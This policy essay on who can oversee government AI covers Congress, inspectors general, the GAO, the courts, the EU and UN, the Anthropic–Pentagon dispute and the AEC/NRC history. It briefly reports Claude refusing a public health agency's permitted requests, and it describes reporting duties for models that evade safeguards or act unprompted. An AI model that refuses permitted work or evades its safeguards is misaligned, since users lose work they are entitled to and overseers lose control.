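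But a report to Congress is useful partly because somebody has to write it. An official who spends five weeks asking field offices why their tests are late will learn a good deal, and may get the tests moving before Congress reads about the delay. Michael said the new method is to "load all the papers" and let the software produce a draft. Those papers contain only what somebody wrote down, so they won't include records of tests that nobody ran.

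AI also makes it easier to hide things. In Australia, Serena Wilson decided to withhold the lawyers' advice on Robodebt from the Ombudsman, and investigators later held her to account for that decision. With AI, an official who leaves one file out of an upload can get a fluent report that omits its contents, and the colleagues who check the draft may never know the file existed.

Congress could ask for the source files and prompts along with each report, and have its own staff question the same documents. The Senate committee's draft would instead require yearly briefings on GenAI.mil, covering how many people use it, how long their prompts are, which models they prefer and what kinds of document they produce. None of these measures covers how often the output is wrong. Another section, on sourcing requirements for AI outputs, sounds more promising. The draft would also repeal some existing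 reporting requirements, which may help more than it seems to, because committee staff can read 300 reports with some care but could hardly do the same with 1,400.

### Inspectors who can look but not order

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to their agency's records, so they don't have to rely on what the agency chooses to report. They can also subpoena documents from contractors, including test results from the company that built a system. They send their findings to the head of the agency and to Congress, but they can't make the agency change a system's settings or switch it off.

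The Pentagon's inspector general has less freedom than most inspectors general. The defence secretary can block an audit that needs access to operational plans or intelligence if he decides that blocking it is necessary for national security. The inspector must then tell Congress. An audit of how Maven chose targets in Iran would probably need both kinds of material.

Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Pentagon, the EPA and Veterans Affairs. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law. She didn't reinstate the inspectors, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

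Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general when he took office in 1981, though he later rehired some. The offices have kept working, and the EPA's inspector general's office published its evaluation of hazardous waste enforcement in April 2026. But when two senators wanted an investigation of the AI tool that marked VA contracts as "munchable", they had to ask an office whose head the president had already dismissed. A cautious successor may also decide not to begin some audits, and nobody can count those.

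The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer because its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. The GAO can demand most agency records and sue if an agency refuses, although it can't sue over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence.

That protection also limits what the GAO can do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, which is the executive's job. So Congress can't give the GAO the power to halt an agency's AI. In 2026 the Court ended protected independence for most regulators. As a result, the president can dismiss most of the officials who can give an agency orders. Auditors are protected from dismissal by him, but they can only give advice.

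The GAO's advice is often good. In April 2026 it published a review of 13 AI purchases by government agencies. Auditors who follow a purchase from its first requirements to its final tests can find mistakes that would never show up in an inventory. But civilian agencies alone list 1,818 AI uses in operation or on trial, and Congress can't learn from 13 cases how common a mistake is. By the GAO's own count, agencies carry out roughly three quarters of its recommendations within four years. That is impressive for an organisation that can't compel anyone, but an agency may replace its AI model several times in that period.

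### When a judge can help

Judges can issue orders that agencies must obey, but such orders are hard to get on military matters. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer at a submarine base lost his job after the Navy refused him a security clearance, and the Supreme Court wouldn't let a civilian board second-guess the refusal. The Court stressed that courts have been reluctant to intrude on military and security decisions.

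Judges often decline to rule on attacks abroad. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought for the family of two Yemeni men killed in an American drone strike, holding that choosing targets was a matter for the president and Congress. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but she asked who would check that power instead and called congressional oversight "a joke".

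People who sue must also show a concrete injury, and courts don't always count being labelled by software as one. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) was about a credit agency whose program compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The program wrongly marked 8,185 people in the case as possible matches. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the company had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the label had stayed in the company's files.

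TransUnion is a private company, but people who sue the government must also show an injury. Someone with a false risk score in an agency's database may be unable to sue until an official acts on it, and even then may not know that the score led to the official's decision.

Secrecy can prevent courts from reviewing what agencies do. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law, and lost five to four because they couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their own calls. About three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks began. One leaked order covered the phone company Verizon, so the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could show that a separate programme collecting phone records affected it. In 2015 an appeals court found that programme unlawful.

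A court order can come too late even when the judge acts within hours. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn back planes taking Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador, but two were already in the air and flew on. The Supreme Court later lifted his order because the migrants had sued in the wrong court. If the government had been acting through software instead of flying planes, Boasberg would have had less time to intervene.

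A judge's order may not protect everyone it should, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that judges generally can't issue injunctions that cover people outside the case. Victims can still bring a class action if they can organise one, and this suits automated decisions quite well because the software has treated them all alike.

Courts have done best with civilian systems that send people a bill. A test case in Australia helped end Robodebt, and unemployed workers in Michigan won a settlement. Those victims had a letter, a sum of money to dispute and no military secrecy in the way. Without these conditions, a court can do very little.

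### Europe and the United Nations

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American rules for civilian agencies, because it is a statute and gives the people affected some rights. It treats AI that helps decide on benefits, asylum or policing as high-risk. A public body that uses such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand, assign trained people to oversee it and register its use in an EU database. Much of the register is public, but police and migration authorities use a closed part. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation.

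The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is no record of how well they work. The act lets each country decide to what extent it will fine its own public authorities. A government that chooses not to fine them may end up relying on embarrassment to make them comply, much as the GAO does.

The act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. A European version of Maven could therefore be used in battle without any of the assessments that a benefits office would need. The rules would apply if a police force borrowed a military system for ordinary policing.

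Countries have tried to fill that gap through the United Nations. Government experts have met in Geneva since 2017 under a treaty on conventional weapons. Many countries favour banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so any military power can block a rule. At the start of 2026 the group had a draft text but no binding agreement, and its mandate ran only until a review conference that November. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a treaty by the end of 2026.

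## Should the companies that build AI be able to limit how governments use it?

At the start of 2026, Congress had passed no law on when a weapon may choose its own targets, and no treaty covered the question. Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, was trying to set a limit by contract, refusing to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to national security.

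### From supplier to security risk

Anthropic's two prohibitions had applied ever since American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agencies had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example. With both prohibitions in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

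That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses through the winter with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording.

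Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits, on the grounds that national security depended on Claude.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade companies that work with the military to do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto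 power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic hostile and warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

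Hegseth had invoked two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

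| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | An older defence purchasing law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | One afterwards was enough |
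| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" in its neutral dictionary sense, which is to control something skilfully. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. The judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that these made no difference, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports.

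Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the words around "manipulate" showed that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, which Anthropic's open refusal plainly wasn't. Under the majority's definition, the Pentagon could designate almost any large AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Henderson's reading avoids this odd result. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about the ruling's effect on contractors who openly enforce their licence terms in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

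The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's posts about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "woke" politics, and on Michael's complaints about its dealings with the press. The D.C. Circuit relied on timing. Amodei had called for limits on military AI for years, but the Pentagon kept buying from Anthropic until he turned down the contract term, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

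The timing is good evidence that the refusal set off the dispute, but it doesn't explain the size of the response. A fear that Claude might fail in Pentagon systems would justify removing it from those systems, but not telling a company that sells boots to the military to stop using Claude for its accounting, as Hegseth's post did.

The designation under the 2018 law still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court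 reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Reasons to let a developer set limits

A developer has seen its model fail in ways that customers haven't. In January Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company wasn't second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations. He thought Claude couldn't yet be trusted to run lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do.

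That is a technical judgment, which the Pentagon can test and a better model might overturn. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was partly technical too, because the company feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was that AI allows surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A developer may well be right about that, but it has no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have.

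Because of the gap in the law, "all lawful uses" restricts the government less than it seems to. The most detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Government agencies have also bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst might need days to reconstruct one person's life from such data, but software could do it for millions of people under the same legal theory. Until Congress acts, a contract may be the only outside limit on autonomous weapons or this kind of surveillance.

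Contracts are also an ordinary way to set limits, since either side can decline to do business with the other. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked security law instead of winding down the relationship through normal purchasing channels.

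### Reasons not to

Voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The appeals court majority held that the president and the defence secretary should weigh the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

If developers can set any conditions they like, some will set them to protect their own business. For example, a company that runs data centres might let the EPA use its model for anything except enforcing air pollution rules against data centres. Most people who admire Anthropic's stand would want the EPA to refuse those terms, and would be angry if it had no other model to use.

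Developers also have commercial interests. Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for publicity, and a reputation for principle probably helps it win customers and staff. But Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, so publicity seems an unlikely reason for refusing. Commercial interests are more likely to leave the public with too few limits than too many. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, and a company that needed the contract more might have given up the last two.

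The Pentagon's security argument changed during the litigation. Michael's memo raised the possibility of "backdoors", but Anthropic produced evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. It can't see the Pentagon's prompts either. The government's remaining argument was that each new Claude is a separate model, and that Anthropic decides through training what it will refuse to do. The Bot Mutiny account quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", meaning that it eventually has to install a newer version.

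There was some evidence of trouble with the government's use of Claude. In 2025 Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

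Most seriously, Michael claims that Anthropic's leaders said in December the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to its limits. No commander could work that way. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, but if Michael's account is accurate, those terms alone could have caused harm in an emergency.

The risk from training is real, but it doesn't justify singling out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Signing the contract wouldn't have removed the risk, since a developer can agree to every lawful use and still train its next model to refuse some of them. A company that planned to sabotage the military would presumably sign any contract and hide its plans.

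### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Most large developers had already loosened their published rules. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, but the company made an exception for American defence agencies that November. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

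OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The terms it published at the time ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and barred its models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. These terms were close to Anthropic's position on surveillance but much weaker on weapons, because the Pentagon's directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he leads a competing company and was not a neutral judge.

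In May the Pentagon made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The phrase is very close to the one Anthropic had rejected.

### Does refusing work?

A supplier's refusal stops an agency only if every other capable supplier also refuses. If each of nine suppliers independently has an 80% chance of turning down a particular use, the chance that all nine refuse is 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

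In practice, companies influence one another's decisions. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so one company's stand might encourage staff elsewhere to demand the same of their employers. But the designation gives their managers a strong reason not to follow Anthropic. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

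An agency can also use an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download. The agency can run the model on its own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer may attach conditions to the download but will struggle to enforce them. In 2024 it emerged that Chinese researchers with military ties had built a chatbot on Llama, despite Meta's ban on military use. Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so they may not be good enough for some tasks.

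Even a signed restriction depends on the customer's honesty. Anthropic never had real oversight of the Pentagon's use of Claude, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model and had no technical means of enforcing its usage terms. Training a model to refuse is the only limit that works without the customer's cooperation, but it also led the D.C. Circuit to call Anthropic a risk.

A company's refusal can still delay the government and draw public attention. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude from its systems, and contractors had to find replacements too. Because Amodei refused openly, voters and legislators learned that the military wanted no contractual limits beyond the law, which they might not have discovered from a classified contract. A developer can thus alert Congress, as in the "fire alarm" oversight that McCubbins and Schwartz described, but Congress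 still has to respond.

### Reporting without a veto

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed that AI developers give the Pentagon more information. According to Vincent, their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more.

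Those companies would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their models' weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy a model. They would also have to report cases in which a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report a security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and a serious flaw or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of discovering that it was "material".

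This would use what a developer knows about its model's failures without letting the developer decide what the military may do. It would also partly address the Pentagon's worry about hidden changes, and a reporting duty is much milder than a blacklist. But companies would presumably be the first to judge which problems are material, and they might be slow to recognise one that could lose them a contract.

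The reports would go to the Pentagon. If a developer warned that its model often mistook ambulances for army trucks, Michael's staff would know, but they could still use the model to pick targets, and the developer might not find out. The bill also does little about AI surveillance, where the danger may come from a model that works as intended. Congress itself would have to limit that use. The bill was only a proposal when Banks and Gillibrand described it to Vincent in October.

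## Would one specialised AI agency be safer?

Under the Banks and Gillibrand proposal, the Pentagon would receive warnings about models it also wants to use. A separate agency with its own experts and the power to act could receive them instead. The United States tried something similar with atomic energy, another dangerous technology that the military used first. Congress put it under a single civilian commission in 1946 and abolished the commission in 1974.

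### Soldiers or civilians

The Army had built the first atomic bombs, and in October 1945 two of its allies in Congress, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson, introduced the bill it wanted. Nine part-time commissioners would have set policy while a full-time administrator ran everything, and serving officers could have filled the top posts. People who leaked secrets would have faced long prison sentences.

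Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb were appalled. They had worked under the Army's secrecy rules during the war and didn't want those rules to continue in peacetime. But Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, at first supported the Army's bill. White House officials worried instead that the president would have little control over the commissioners.

Senator Brien McMahon offered a rival bill that December, with five full-time civilian commissioners, and President Truman backed civilian control. After news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, nervous senators gave the military back some of its influence. A committee of officers would follow the commission's weapons work, and a serving officer would head its weapons division. Truman signed the law in August 1946.

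Civilian control of nuclear weapons mattered less than either its supporters or its opponents had expected. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept the bombs at first, and in 1948 Truman refused to hand them to the military. But the AEC's main job was to make more bombs, and the US stockpile grew from nine in 1946 to more than 18,000 by 1960. When three of the five commissioners opposed building a hydrogen bomb in 1949, Truman ordered it anyway. A civilian AI agency that supplied models to the Pentagon would probably find it just as hard to refuse its largest customer.

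### Promoting and policing the same reactors

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, which still made weapons, to encourage the new industry and keep it safe. These two jobs conflicted whenever a safety finding might put people off nuclear power.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published an estimate that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1965 its experts updated the study for the larger reactors that companies were planning, and the worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths. The AEC didn't release the update until 1973. Officials had an excuse, because the experts had assumed that nearly everything would go wrong and couldn't estimate how likely that was, but the AEC had published the 1957 figure despite the same weakness.

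The best-known dispute began in 1969, when the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed 400,000 American infants. Arthur Tamplin, a scientist at the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California, checked the claim and estimated that the true figure was at most about 4,000. AEC officials were happy to see Sternglass refuted, but they wanted Tamplin to leave his own estimate out of the article, and he refused.

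That autumn Tamplin and John Gofman, who had founded Livermore's biomedical division, turned to the limits on radiation from nuclear power. They calculated that if every American received the average dose the rules allowed, about 17,000 more people would get cancer each year, and they called for a limit ten times lower. The AEC correctly answered that reactors exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of the permitted dose. But if the industry didn't need such a generous limit, lowering it would have cost very little.

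Livermore then took away most of Tamplin's staff, and Gofman lost the AEC's funding for his cancer research. The laboratory denied that it was punishing them. In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the permitted dose would cause about 6,000 cancer deaths a year if everyone received it. That was far below the 32,000 that Gofman and Tamplin were claiming by then, but the committee still called the limit unnecessarily high. The two men had probably exaggerated the danger but been right that the limit was too high. The AEC had already proposed much tighter targets for reactors in 1971, so it could respond to criticism even though it treated its critics badly.

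### Did the split work?

In October 1974 Congress split the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and licensing, and another agency, later absorbed by the Department of Energy, took over weapons and research. One reason was public distrust, and another was the oil crisis, which had persuaded the White House that it needed a single body for all energy research.

Most of the AEC's regulators moved to the NRC and kept their habits. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and misleading instruments confused the operators. The NRC didn't make sure that operators at other plants learned from this. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted. A presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude had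 survived the split. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator answerable to the president, but Congress kept the commission.

A regulator with no duty to promote an industry, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can still be too lenient with it. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant came close to a serious accident in 2002 after the NRC let its owner postpone a shutdown for inspection. When workers finally looked, acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, and only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general found that concern for the owner's finances had influenced the delay.

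Many critics now make the opposite complaint, that the NRC is too cautious because people blame it for accidents but not for plants that nobody built. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proposed reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, or one death on average. Without it, the region would burn coal for 40 years, and the smoke would kill five people a year, or 200 in all. Approving the reactor would save 199 lives on average. But an official who wants to avoid blame has reason to refuse, because approving it could mean explaining an accident to Congress, while nobody would connect the 200 deaths with a refusal.

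President Trump took up this complaint in May 2025, when he ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. His order noted that only two of the reactors approved since 1978 had begun commercial operation. This is weaker evidence for the complaint than it seems, because utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, including those ordered while the AEC was still in charge. High costs and slowing demand for electricity explain much of this. Some of the NRC's caution may also have prevented accidents, though both prevented accidents and unbuilt reactors are hard to count.

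The two complaints are compatible, because an agency that follows its own interests could be lenient with working plants and harsh with new types of reactor. Shutting down a working plant costs its owner millions of dollars, and the owner will protest loudly. A new type of reactor has no customers yet, so delay is safer for the regulator. An AI regulator might hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of people already use, yet take years to approve a safer replacement.

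### Selling the seabed and inspecting it

The Minerals Management Service, created inside the Interior Department in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and enforced safety rules on their rigs. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's revenue offices had taken gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs and had sex with the companies' employees.

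In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP and its contractors made the mistakes that caused the explosion, and nothing connects it to the gifts. But a presidential commission found that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety. It had too few inspectors, and many lacked the training to check such complicated rigs.

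The department soon split the agency into three, for leasing, safety and revenue. This formally removed the conflict but didn't create the missing expertise. Six years after the spill, the GAO still found old weaknesses in how the new safety bureau investigated accidents.

### Choices for Congress

The clearest lesson is that the organisation regulating a technology should not also use or promote it. An organisation that does all three has a reason to hide bad results. Separation alone is not enough, though, because the new safety bodies inherited the old staff and still knew less than the companies they regulated.

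It is harder to decide whether to have one body or several. AI experts are scarce, and a central agency could use the same few people to test models for every department. But it would know much less about each department's work than the department does. Central testers could find faults in a model, but the EPA, for example, would still need its own chemists to notice when the model was unsuited to a task.

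A regulator's funding can give it a reason to be too lenient or too slow. The Minerals Management Service collected more revenue when companies drilled more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and bills applicants by the hour. Congress still sets its total budget, so slow reviews don't automatically increase it, but applicants bear much of the cost of delay. An AI agency funded by fees would depend on a handful of very large developers. If Congress funded it instead, the agency would avoid that dependence but could lose funding after an unpopular decision.

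Staffing matters too, because officers know what a weapon has to do in battle, while civilians are less likely to need a good performance report from a general who wants the weapon. The 1946 compromise used both. It gave officers formal access to the commission's weapons work, but it didn't give scientists who disagreed with the commission similar protection that would have helped Gofman and Tamplin.

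Congress also tried to protect the AEC's commissioners. They served five-year terms, and a president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The law gives NRC commissioners the same protection, but Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving a cause.

### What *Slaughter* took away

The law used the same words to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities. Slaughter sued. The Supreme Court had upheld this protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and so wasn't really executive.

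Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that theory in the majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*. When an agency carries out a law against private parties, he wrote, it exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court, and he considered all of this executive power. The Constitution gives that power to the president, so he concluded that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who runs such an agency.

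This rule would clearly cover an agency that licensed AI models or ordered companies to withdraw them. The Court did not decide whether it covers the NRC, but the Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now fire members of dozens of commissions at will.

Roberts also made the practical argument that voters know whom to blame when the president is in charge, and that an agency protected from the president tends to become more dependent on Congress. The AEC's history supports the second point. A joint congressional committee that was very keen on nuclear power supervised the AEC closely, and the AEC's independence from the White House did nothing to protect it from that.

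Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that the ruling upset more than a century of settled practice. A different objection, made in an essay in The UnPopulist, is that the executive has become so large that it needs a separation of powers within it, mainly to protect expertise. In an outbreak or a financial crisis, the people who know what to do are rarely elected politicians. According to the essay, commissions are "a very imperfect means" of protecting these experts, but they at least slow down an incompetent president.

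The same could be true of an AI agency. But Kemeny's inquiry into Three Mile Island wanted to get rid of the NRC's commissioners because it thought nobody was properly in charge. Protecting commissioners from the president helps when the agency's experts are right and the president is wrong, but it also protects commissioners who ignore their experts.

### What independence is left

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, which goes back to the early national banks. On the same day, it ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as narrow and about his failure to let her argue her case first. A new AI agency would have no history like the Fed's to rely on.

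According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate can still refuse to confirm unsuitable nominees, and Congress can still divide power among agencies or require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or more than a bare majority, before it acts.

Imagine an AI commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other party. Approving a model takes four votes, so at least one member from the other party has to agree. If the president dismisses both of those members, as Trump did at the FTC, only three remain, and the commission can't approve any model until the Senate confirms a fourth. The rule therefore gives the Senate some power, even though it can't protect members from dismissal.

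Such a deadlock would stop every new model if developers must wait for the commission's approval, but none if they can release a model unless the commission objects. Congress would have to choose between these rules carefully, because a president could benefit from a deadlock under either one by leaving seats empty.

A mistake would also be hard to correct later. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would end up controlling them. According to the Congressional Research Service, he thinks Congress may now need a veto-proof majority to take that power back, since few presidents would willingly give it up. Anyone designing an AI agency should therefore assume that a president they distrust will one day control it.

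The opinion leaves more room for bodies that only gather information. Roberts distinguished the power to enforce a law from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate, and he accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could therefore probably protect the head of an office that tests AI and reports to Congress, as it protects the head of the GAO, but that office too could only advise.

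The ruling left open how much protection from dismissal more junior officials, including ordinary civil servants, can keep. Their protection could matter more to an AI agency than that of its commissioners. If a president can dismiss the engineers who test a model as easily as the person who signs their report, the engineers may test less honestly long before the report is ready to sign.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

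Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious American proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September 2026. It would create a new cabinet department to monitor advanced AI at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and enforce a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at most mental tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

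Casar and Sanders's proposal would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

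The sponsors argue that companies shouldn't decide for themselves how much risk everyone else must bear. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments are "not how this works in any other industry". Sanders thought it irresponsible to let companies keep building more advanced AI if their leaders admit they are losing control. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes supporters who work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the present course.

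The critics have several different complaints. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their account the ban would cover AI that companies already have. The bill would also punish reckless violations, not just deliberate ones. The ban's breadth is a serious drafting problem, though Congress could fix it by defining the traits more narrowly.

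Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) objects to specialised technology laws in general. He expects large companies to shape any rules meant for them, and regulators to guess badly about where the technology is going. He argues that by the time a guess proves wrong, the procedures for changing a rule may have become so slow that agencies avoid them. He prefers old, general law, such as the right to sue over an injury. The examples of the AEC and the NRC partly support him on both capture and delay. But lawsuits are a poor substitute when the government causes the harm, since many of its victims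 can't get into court.

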